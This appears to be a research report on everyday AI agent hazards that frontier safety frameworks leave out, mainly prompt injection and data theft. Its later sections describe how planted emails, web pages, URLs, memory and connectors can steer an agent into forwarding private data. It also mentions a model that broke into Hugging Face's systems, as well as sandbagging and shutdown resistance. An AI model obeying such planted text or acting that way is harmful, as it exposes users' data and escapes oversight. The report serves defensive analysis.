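# Agent hazards outside the capability categories of frontier safety frameworks

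## Agent products and frontier safety frameworks

In an agent product, an AI model acts on a user's behalf through tools such as a browser, an email account, a terminal or a payment card. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. Both companies also publish a frontier safety framework, a developer's policy for assessing and limiting the most severe risks of its strongest models. These frameworks concentrate on a few abilities that could cause mass harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The everyday hazards of agents include following an instruction that a stranger hid in an email, sending private files to the wrong person, deleting a folder and paying for the wrong hotel. Developers mostly deal with these hazards through safeguards inside the product rather than through the thresholds and formal decisions of their frameworks.

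### How an agent carries out a task

A language model by itself takes in text or images and produces text. It can suggest a train but cannot buy the ticket unless developers connect it to other software. The term "agent" has no settled definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model set up to plan, reason and use tools in repeated steps, with much less human help than earlier systems needed. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

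Tools are the programs that the agent can call, such as a web browser, a mailbox search or a payment form. The harness, sometimes called scaffolding, is the software that connects the model to these tools. It gives the model its instructions, runs the commands that the model writes and returns the results. Permissions determine what each tool can access and do. An agent with permission to read a mailbox can look up a date, and if it also has permission to send mail, it can write to the user's employer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a tool's risk depends on what data it can reach, what it can change and its ability to communicate beyond set boundaries.

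Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return train to Milan for a trade fair, says the dates are in an email, and sets a limit of 200 euros. The harness passes this request to the model with a description of the available tools. The emails are not yet in the model's input, so the model writes a tool call, a short structured command, to search for messages about the fair. The harness runs the search and adds the matching messages to the model's context, the material the model works from at each step. The model finds the dates there and then writes a call to open a railway's website.

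The model then reads a page, chooses an action and reads the next page, repeating this loop perhaps dozens of times. Some agents receive the page as text. Operator, a browsing agent that OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025, worked from screenshots and used a cursor and keyboard much as a person would, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025). (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model or product.) The agent booking the trip compares departures, picks a fare, fills in the passenger's name and reaches the payment page.

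Closing the browser tab would undo nearly everything up to this point, but the last click takes money from the account. Payments, sent messages and deletions are consequential actions, meaning they change something outside the conversation. OpenAI designed Operator to ask the user for approval before completing such an action. If the user approves, the agent pays for the ticket and may then email the itinerary to a colleague, if requested.

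By the end of the task, the context contains the user's request, some private correspondence, and text by people the user has never met, such as the railway's copywriters, advertisers, and anyone whose email matched the search. The harm that can result when something goes wrong depends heavily on the agent's permissions. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an attack that achieves little against an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with few tools, could lead to data theft or unauthorised system changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. Some developers therefore let users grant access to a sensitive source for one occasion only, or run the agent in a logged-out mode, without the user's credentials. These restrictions make the agent less useful. Without access to the mailbox, for example, it would have to ask the user for the dates of the fair.

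### Hazards to the user and misuse by the user

Four hazards arise from this arrangement. Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions hidden in content that an agent reads change what the agent does. For example, an email from an unknown sender might contain a command to collect sensitive messages and forward them. Data exfiltration is the transfer of a user's private data to someone who should not have it. An unintended consequential action is one nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files after a user says "clean up my desktop". A wrong or unauthorised purchase occurs when the agent buys the wrong item or pays for something the user never approved.

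These hazards overlap. Prompt injection can cause a leak, a deletion or a bad purchase, but each of these can also happen without an attacker. Bengio and colleagues cite a case in which an agent exposed a user's private image by passing it to a third-party tool.

In all these cases, the user has asked for something legitimate and may be harmed by the result, though a misdirected email or payment can hurt other people too. In misuse, by contrast, the user wants the harm. OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by who was at fault: the user might request a harmful task, the model might make a harmful mistake, or a website might be hostile. Its example of a harmful request, which Operator refused, was to order regulated chemicals to a home address. The system card for a later Operator, built on OpenAI's o3 model, again separates harmful requests from actions that go against the user's intent.

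Malicious use and harm to well-meaning users need different remedies. Refusing a request stops a user with bad intentions but doesn't help someone who only wants a train ticket. A confirmation prompt protects the traveller, but a person ordering illegal chemicals would click yes. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction. Its account of agent security covers attacks on agents in benign use and accidental harm to users, but excludes malicious actors who use agents for cyberattacks, who are a central concern of frontier safety frameworks.

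### What a frontier safety framework contains

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve frameworks, describes them as company policies for identifying, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September that year and was the first such framework from any company, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year.

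A few companies already had frontier safety frameworks when the AI Seoul Summit opened on 21 May 2024. That day, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea secured voluntary commitments from 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), says each company would publish a framework explaining at what point severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation. In the most extreme circumstances, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks.

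According to GovAI, frontier safety frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations, but the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of the company's approach.

Most frameworks make what Bengio and colleagues call an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to apply certain protections if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, begins with capability categories, the kinds of dangerous ability that the developer monitors. OpenAI has three, which it calls Tracked Categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It chooses them by several tests, one of which is that the harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people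 killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A capability threshold is the level of ability within a category at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice with only a basic technical background create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

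Developers use evaluations to determine a model's capability level and the safeguards it needs. They try to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test could miss a dangerous ability that a determined user would find. For a model at High in this category, OpenAI requires strict security controls, along with protections against misuse before outside users get access. At Critical, the company commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the higher standard.

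Finally, someone must make a framework determination, the formal decision under a framework on whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. A product mitigation is a safeguard that the developer builds into a product and manages outside the framework's thresholds and determinations, such as Operator's request for confirmation before a purchase.

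Frameworks vary a good deal around this pattern. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting deployment in nine, though not the same nine. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, whereas most others describe what a model could help someone do. Anthropic has moved furthest from its own starting point. Its version history records a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. The recommendations still start from capability thresholds, but they replace the earlier fixed safety levels with a call for a strong argument that the risk is low.

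### Where agent hazards fall

METR tabulated the threats that each of the twelve frameworks covered in December 2025. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common, while prompt injection, the theft of a user's data and mistaken purchases do not appear in the table. Cohere's framework comes closest to covering such hazards because it includes harm from ordinary use with no malicious user, but its examples are unlawful discrimination and insecure code. Several frameworks list misalignment or loss of control, but Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no practical way to regain it. They class the ordinary failures of present-day agents, such as deleting the wrong files, under reliability.

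At least two companies made this omission deliberately. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its wider safety work addresses many harms below the severe level, and that it set a high bar for the framework so that the gravest risks would receive proportionate attention. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risk and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

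When OpenAI released Operator, it rated the agent under the version of the Preparedness Framework then in force. Operator was rated Low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity and model autonomy, and Medium for persuasion. A rating above Medium after mitigation would have barred deployment. The same system card covers model mistakes and prompt injections in a separate section, and the scorecard rates neither. Yet some of the same skills were relevant to both parts. To assess autonomy, OpenAI tested whether Operator could reach the last step of a payment on a website that rents out computer processors, because an AI system that can acquire resources for itself might be able to copy and sustain itself. In the product, the same ability to get through a checkout created a less serious risk, that the agent would buy the wrong item, such as the wrong pair of shoes.

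Ordinary product work may be enough when an agent's mistake wastes one person's afternoon or loses them the price of a pair of shoes. But agents now act for many people at once, often with access to their correspondence and money. A developer that handles the resulting hazards as product mitigations makes no determination about them under its frontier safety framework, which may leave some of them ungoverned.

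## How frameworks decide which risks count

OpenAI decides what belongs in its Preparedness Framework by putting each risk through five tests. They date from version 2 of the document, last updated on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI drew on Meta's framework when it wrote them. An ability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
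- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the ability whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model, meaning an account of who does what and with what result, ends in severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could produce the outcome with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI, at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same kind of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

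OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not specify how likely such harm must be. Most other developers do not specify a likelihood either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that frontier frameworks, in contrast to risk management in aviation and nuclear power, typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

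Biological weapons clearly meet the criteria. OpenAI can trace a path from a model's laboratory advice to a novice who releases a known pathogen. Its tests cover the stages from the first idea to acquiring, preparing and releasing the material. An attack could kill thousands of people, and that harm would be irreversible. The High threshold includes the comparison with 2021, since it concerns how much the model adds to the tools a novice had then.

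OpenAI's Research Categories cover abilities that don't meet its criteria but still concern it. OpenAI develops threat models and evaluations for these abilities and waits to see whether the risks mature. Version 2 of its framework has five Research Categories: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, sandbagging (behaving differently in a safety test than in real use), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. The everyday hazards of agent products are neither in this list nor among the abilities that meet the criteria.

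### The four agent hazards against the five criteria

The verdicts below are inferences from the wording of the criteria, not OpenAI's own. A single failure is enough to keep a hazard out.

| Hazard | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Arguable | Arguable | Fails, short of an enormous attack | Arguable | Arguable |
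| Data exfiltration | Arguable | Arguable | Fails, short of an enormous leak | Fails | Passes |
| Unintended consequential action | Arguable | Arguable | Fails | Fails | Arguable |
| Wrong or unauthorised purchase | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A path from prompt injection to severe harm is easy to sketch. An attacker could plant one instruction in text that a vast number of agents will read, and every agent with a payment method would send money. The same attack could instead collect private files. No attacker coordinates an agent's own mistakes, so for those to cause severe harm they would need a shared cause, such as a model update that makes every copy delete the same kind of file. It is hard to sketch any such path for mistaken purchases, because people notice when the wrong item arrives and send it back.

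Testers can count how often an injected instruction works, or how often an agent deletes something it should have kept. However, OpenAI's criterion requires tests of an ability, and susceptibility to injection is a weakness, which need not grow as a model gets stronger. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, yet it resists prompt injection significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In other cases, ability and susceptibility may rise together. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite work in which models that followed instructions better were easier to hijack in some settings, and they treat the conditions under which this happens as an open question. A threshold defined by ability would therefore be a poor guide to the danger. The total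 damage also depends on how many people use the product and what permissions they grant, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

This objection isn't decisive because OpenAI defines two Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, by a model's propensity as well as its ability. It could also define a category by how readily an agent obeys strangers if it thought the stakes were high enough.

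Whether a hazard is net new depends on how one describes the outcome. Large thefts of personal data, accidental deletions and wrong orders all happened well before 2021. There is a stronger case for calling prompt injection net new, because OpenAI's wording allows for a change in cost or in the kind of attacker. Someone with no technical skill can now write a paragraph that directs another person's software, already logged in to that person's accounts, to hand over their emails. A sceptic would answer that the outcome is still a stolen mailbox, which was possible with a phishing email in 2020.

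Data exfiltration fits the last criterion best, because disclosure can't be undone. Deleted data may be lost permanently unless the user has a backup. Money can leave an account in seconds, but a bank may recover it, and a shop will often refund an unwanted order. However, OpenAI's wording applies to the severe harm as a whole. If losses take months to reach a severe total, the developer has months to fix the fault.

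Prompt injection also fits awkwardly into OpenAI's account of how severe harm happens. The company plans separate safeguards for two main routes, a malicious user who exploits the model and a misaligned model that causes the harm by itself. When a hidden instruction hijacks an agent, the attacker is a third party who never had an account, the user is innocent, and the model may have no harmful aim of its own.

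### How many small losses make a severe harm

Severity is the hardest test for all four hazards, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each affected account loses $1,000, a figure assumed here for convenience. The number of accounts needed to reach a given total is the total divided by the loss per account. Taking $200 billion as the bottom of "hundreds of billions", the sum is:

$200,000,000,000 ÷ $1,000 = 200,000,000 accounts

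Losses of $200 billion would require 200 million people to lose $1,000 each, or two billion people to lose $100 each on a purchase. Both figures count only the attacks or mistakes that succeed. If an injected instruction worked on one agent in a hundred, an attacker taking $1,000 each time would have to reach 20 billion accounts, more than twice the number of people alive. The other half of the definition, thousands of deaths or grave injuries, is even further from what a shopping or email agent ordinarily does.

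OpenAI works with a much lower figure in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. There, OpenAI counts among systemic risks the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. At $1,000 per account, that takes:

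$1,000,000,000 ÷ $1,000 = 1,000,000 accounts

This is one two-hundredth of the number the Preparedness Framework implies. At the same success rate of one in a hundred, the attacker would have to reach 100 million agents, a very large number but no longer an absurd one. OpenAI also presents the figures as one example of severe harm, so the framework does not strictly exclude a somewhat smaller loss.

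The words "single incident" matter as much as the dollar figure. If an attacker sent the same poisoned email to users of a popular agent over one weekend, and a million of the agents each transferred $1,000, the $1 billion loss would plainly be one incident. A million users could also lose $1,000 each over a year because their agents booked the wrong flight, canceled the wrong contract or deleted work that someone had to pay to redo. Those losses would also total $1 billion, but with no common cause they would not clearly be one incident.

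Many real cases would fall between these two. A dozen criminal groups might exploit one weakness for six months, or a faulty update might cause scattered errors until the developer withdraws it. OpenAI's definition does not specify whether to count such a case as one incident or as thousands, and that choice would determine whether the loss reaches the threshold. Stolen correspondence is even harder to include in the total because it has no agreed monetary value.

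The Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm is not limited to a single incident, so in principle scattered losses that add up to $200 billion could qualify. However, the framework also requires that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which excludes much of what a single-incident limit would. Losses that build up slowly and that banks and shops can partly reverse do not meet this requirement.

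Even a loss as large as the billion-dollar weekend counts only if it fits one of a framework's risk categories. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Cyber offence comes closest, but OpenAI describes it as the risk that a model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by lowering the barriers for malicious actors. The weekend attacker needs no such help, only a paragraph placed where a million agents will read it and act on it. Loss of control covers some unauthorised conduct by a model itself, but in this attack the agents follow a thief's instructions.

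### When a new agent triggers testing

OpenAI uses the five criteria to choose what to watch for. A separate clause on testing scope governs which releases it must examine. Under that clause, OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework to a release, whether new or updated, if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report already addresses the corresponding risks. (A Safeguards Report is the company's internal record of the protections on a release and the risk that remains.)

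OpenAI's framework covers, for example, every frontier model the company plans to release and any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only its own staff use. Significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as releasing the weights or adding significant new features, also count if they make the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Smaller updates count when they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

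Suppose OpenAI gives a payment card to an agent that could previously only browse. Most people would call that a significant new feature, and it gives users a new way to lose money. But it brings the model no closer to helping a novice make a pathogen, breaking into well-defended systems or accelerating AI research, so the clause would not require new testing, even if the agent often bought the wrong thing. OpenAI does test the same skill when the goods are dangerous, since its biological evaluations examine whether a system can order precursor materials online.

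Zhang and colleagues argue that current governance arrangements do little to address agents directly. They write that frontier safety policies, along with several laws and standards, contain no references to "agent", "agentic" or autonomous AI systems. This is wrong for OpenAI's framework. Version 2, published about a year before their paper, uses the word "agentic" in its testing clause and in its explanation of why OpenAI revised the document. One of its Research Categories, Long-range Autonomy, concerns systems that carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

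Their broader complaint holds up better. Agents matter in OpenAI's framework as a means of reaching thresholds in biology, cybersecurity or AI research. Zhang and colleagues are concerned with other problems, such as errors that cascade through a many-step plan, memory that an attacker can manipulate, and responsibility that becomes hard to trace when one agent delegates to another. A product could have all of these problems without plausibly reaching a threshold.

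A recent launch followed the same division. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix about "dots" to Astra's system card. Dots are always-on agents that handle recurring work across email, text messages and the workplace chat service Slack. Under preparedness, OpenAI assesses only biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity, and carries over Astra's ratings of High and Critical. Under robustness, it reports tests of malicious emails designed to extract private information or divert payments. Under alignment, it covers destructive actions and unapproved spending. The Safety Advisory Group considered the safeguards for dots before the launch, so this agent product did go through the framework's procedure. But Astra had already crossed two thresholds, and a similar product built on a weaker model might not have gone through that procedure.

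### The removal of persuasion

Developers can also remove a risk from a framework. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a category for persuasion, and the company rated Operator on it in January 2025. Three months later, version 2 dropped the category. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported the change in *Fortune*, under a headline stating that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

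OpenAI gave two reasons for no longer tracking persuasion. It said persuasion risks did not meet the criteria for inclusion under the framework's definition of severe harm, but did not explain which of the five criteria they failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards and state legislation for tracing the origin of AI-generated content. It would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. In the same revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons but kept them as a Research Category, which it did not do for persuasion.

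The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing and reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to evaluate it, had recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. Mowshowitz accepted that moderate persuasion risks could be left to other teams and to society, but doubted that any society-level response could cope with persuasion at the Critical level. In version 1, a model reached that level if it could produce content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. Mowshowitz added that a preparedness framework exists so that a company tracks and evaluates risks long before they become problems.

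Other developers did not follow OpenAI's lead. In September 2025, Google added a category for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a Google DeepMind representative said the lab had developed a new suite of evaluations for this ability, including some with human participants. This partly answers the case for removal, because it suggests that a developer can at least try to measure the risk.

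OpenAI then brought back harmful manipulation as one of the four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework. It defines three capability tiers for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It says monitoring after release may address such risks better than evaluating the model beforehand.

A company could justify leaving agent hazards to product teams on the same grounds: the harm falls below the severe level, and the best remedies lie in the system around the model. Mowshowitz's reply is strongest for hazards with an extreme version that could arrive quickly. For prompt injection, that version is a mass attack on agents that hold payment details, and a developer that waited for the first billion-dollar loss would act too late. Mistaken purchases, such as an agent ordering the wrong shoes, have no comparable extreme. OpenAI's two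 frameworks now treat manipulation differently, which shows that whether a framework covers a risk depends on company policy and law as well as on the risk itself.

### What other developers track

Google DeepMind sorts risks much as OpenAI does. The contents page of version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, lists three areas of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; and harmful manipulation. A separate part covers machine-learning research and misalignment. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, to identify the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. It also said it applies mitigations before a model reaches these levels. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. These thresholds add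 gradations within areas the company already monitors, but not a new area for what can go wrong in an agent product.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy counts a risk only if it is catastrophic. The policy includes recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, with rules for external review. A policy based on reports could in principle cover a new kind of harm more easily than one based on a fixed list of categories, but it would cover an agent's everyday mistakes only if they counted as catastrophic.

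METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, including those from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These four omit agent hazards, as the frameworks generally do. Meta also had some influence on which risks OpenAI included, because OpenAI adapted Meta's criteria.

This approach also sidelines harms other than agent hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that existing frameworks focus on a subset of risk domains, and names unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery as prominent risks that receive less emphasis. Like agent hazards, both can injure many people one at a time, and a test designed around a single catastrophe gives little weight to such harms however long they continue.

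### A framework under revision

When OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, it wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework again before any model got there. It had not yet done so when it determined, on 7 August 2026, that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the framework and needed a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already in progress and that most of the existing document dated back to 2023. The announcement followed the discovery that another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

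OpenAI released Astra without waiting for the new text. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, judged the model against the Critical cybersecurity threshold using almost the same wording as version 2, and OpenAI released the model two days later. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs.

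The revision could widen the range of risks OpenAI counts, but OpenAI has stated other aims for it. The company wants to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to take better account of the environments in which models operate. Its new internal monitoring is meant to detect unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour. These resemble the agent hazards, but OpenAI's concern is that a powerful model might act against its developer's restrictions during training or testing. None of the announced changes would lower the threshold for severe harm or add a category for harms such as a customer's agent sending money to the wrong person.

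## Prompt injection and the theft of data from user accounts

Prompt injection is the closest of the four agent hazards to the kind of harm that frontier safety frameworks cover. The attacker needs only a way to get text to the agent while it works for the user, not the user's password.

### How a planted text becomes a leak

Suppose an assistant can search a user's mailbox, read messages and send replies, and the user asks it each morning to summarise the new mail. An attacker sends the user an email that looks mostly like routine business but includes instructions for the assistant to find certain messages and forward them to an outside address.

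The harness fetches the new messages and adds them to the model's context, alongside the user's request. The model chooses its next step based on everything in the context, including the attacker's passage. If it treats that passage as part of its task, it writes a tool call to search the mailbox, for example for contracts. The harness runs the search, because the user gave the assistant permission to search, and returns the results. The model then writes a second call to email the results, and the harness runs that too. Both calls are valid and come from the user's own account, so the mail system has no break-in to detect. The user gets a summary of the morning's mail and may not notice anything wrong.

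An agent can also leak data through the web addresses it requests. When a program loads a web page or an image, it sends the address to a server, and that address can include extra text. If an agent adds private data to an address on the attacker's server and requests it, the attacker can read the data in the server's log. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says the number of such channels is almost limitless, and he includes links that the user has to click.

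Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. In a direct injection, the attacker types the hostile text into the AI system. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves it in a page, document or message that the system later retrieves. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake and colleagues gave an early systematic account of indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built. They argued that once an application retrieves outside text and calls other services, strangers can attack its users remotely.

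Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into producing what its vendor forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. Prompt injection puts an application's users at risk, but developers who confuse it with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model's vendor.

### Why models lack a firm boundary

A language model processes the user's request and any email it reads as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers can mark where the request ends and the email begins, and they can train the model to give the request priority. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and training makes the model more likely to prioritize the request without guaranteeing that it will.

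Web developers have faced a similar problem since the 1990s. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname, into its query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can make the database run it, and may be able to read or change all the data. Willison named prompt injection after this attack, known as SQL injection, because both arise from mixing trusted and untrusted text.

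Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) recalls that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the same comparison two years earlier, when it suggested prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025 an NCSC technical director, David C, called the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so developers can use a parameterised query to fix the command in advance and pass the visitor's entry separately as a value. The engine never runs that value as a command, whatever it contains. A language model offers no equivalent. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden text both reach the model as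 text to continue.

The comparison is therefore accurate about the cause of prompt injection but misleading about how to fix it. David C prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer access rights tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C expects that with language models they can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. Google's Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that developers cannot solve the problem once and move on.

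Both judgements concern today's models, and a future design might separate instructions from data more firmly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this separation as an open research problem and does not assume that a solution exists. Researchers still lack a precise definition of the separation that they can provably enforce.

Even a perfect boundary between data and instructions might not suit agents, because they often have to follow instructions they find while doing a task. Someone who asks an agent to register them for a conference wants it to follow the organiser's directions on the registration page. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that a defence cannot meaningfully separate data from instructions without disrupting the tasks it is meant to protect. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's purpose, and an attacker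 can word a malicious instruction so that it seems to.

An attacker can also misdirect an agent without giving it instructions. If a thief changes the account number on an invoice, an agent that obeys only its user will still pay the thief. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) treats injected instructions as one category of a wider problem, in which a model mistakes an attacker's text for another part of its context.

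### The three conditions for theft

An agent that follows a hostile instruction can steal data only under certain conditions. Willison names three, which he collectively calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The inbox assistant meets all three through the mailbox alone, since the mailbox holds the user's correspondence, accepts messages from anyone, and can send mail to any address.

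Suppose first that the user gives the assistant a separate mailbox for public enquiries, with nothing confidential in it. The attacker's email still enters the context, and the model may still follow the instructions in it, but the search finds nothing worth stealing.

Alternatively, the assistant keeps its access to the whole correspondence, but the harness passes on only messages from approved senders, so the attacker's email never reaches the model. This protection fails if someone takes over an approved sender's account or an approved sender forwards the hostile text.

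The user could also let the assistant read everything but send mail only to approved recipients, and block it from loading outside web addresses. The model may still follow all of the attacker's instructions, search for the contracts and try to forward them, but the harness blocks that attempt. The restrictions have to cover every way data can leave, including through images in the assistant's answers.

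The task often rules out one of these restrictions. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that reviews code submitted by a stranger. The agent has to read untrusted content, so the developer has to remove its access to secrets or its network connection. An assistant that summarises a person's mail needs both private data and strangers' messages, so the outgoing channel is the easiest to restrict. The assistant could then no longer answer a new customer on its own.

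The three conditions apply only to theft. An assistant with no way to send anything out could still obey an instruction to delete the mailbox.

### Data in the context and data in connected accounts

Some attacks take only what the agent already has in its context, such as the current conversation or a document the user has just opened. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes one against xAI's Grok. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, hid encrypted instructions on a web page. Filters that scan a page as plain text missed them, but Grok decrypted them while summarising the page and sent the user's chats and other personal information to an address the attacker controlled. xAI had known of the flaw since June, and Grok was still leaking data when the report appeared in August.

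An attacker who can make the agent fetch data could steal more than is already in its context. In the inbox example, the contracts entered the context only after the hostile email prompted the agent to search for them. The attacker could then reach anything the agent has permission to open, which may be years of correspondence. David C advises developers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

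An attacker can sometimes reach connected accounts without injecting any text. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that the firm Manifold Security had found such a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant runs one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether the click was real. Another browser extension could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. If the user had switched on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking, it did this silently. The victim had to have the hostile extension installed, so the attack is harder to spread than one sent by email.

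### Memory and third-party connectors

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next so that users don't have to repeat themselves. If an attacker's text enters these notes, it can keep affecting the agent long after the original source is gone, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent retrieves in a routine web search can corrupt its memory and alter its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Someone monitoring either session might see nothing unusual.

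Memory can also bring the three conditions together across sessions. A cautious user might let an agent browse the open web in one session, with no access to private data, and handle confidential files in another, with no web pages. But if the sessions share a memory, the agent can recall an instruction from a web page while it is handling the files, and theft becomes possible if it can also send data out.

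Connectors create similar combinations within one session. Users attach outside services to an agent through standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and Zhang and colleagues report more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that offer such services. A connector that is not itself malicious can still deliver hostile text. Willison cites one for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone could post an issue, meaning a bug report or request, on a public project. The connector met all three conditions without any other tool, because it could read that issue, open the user's private projects and publish their contents in a proposed code change.

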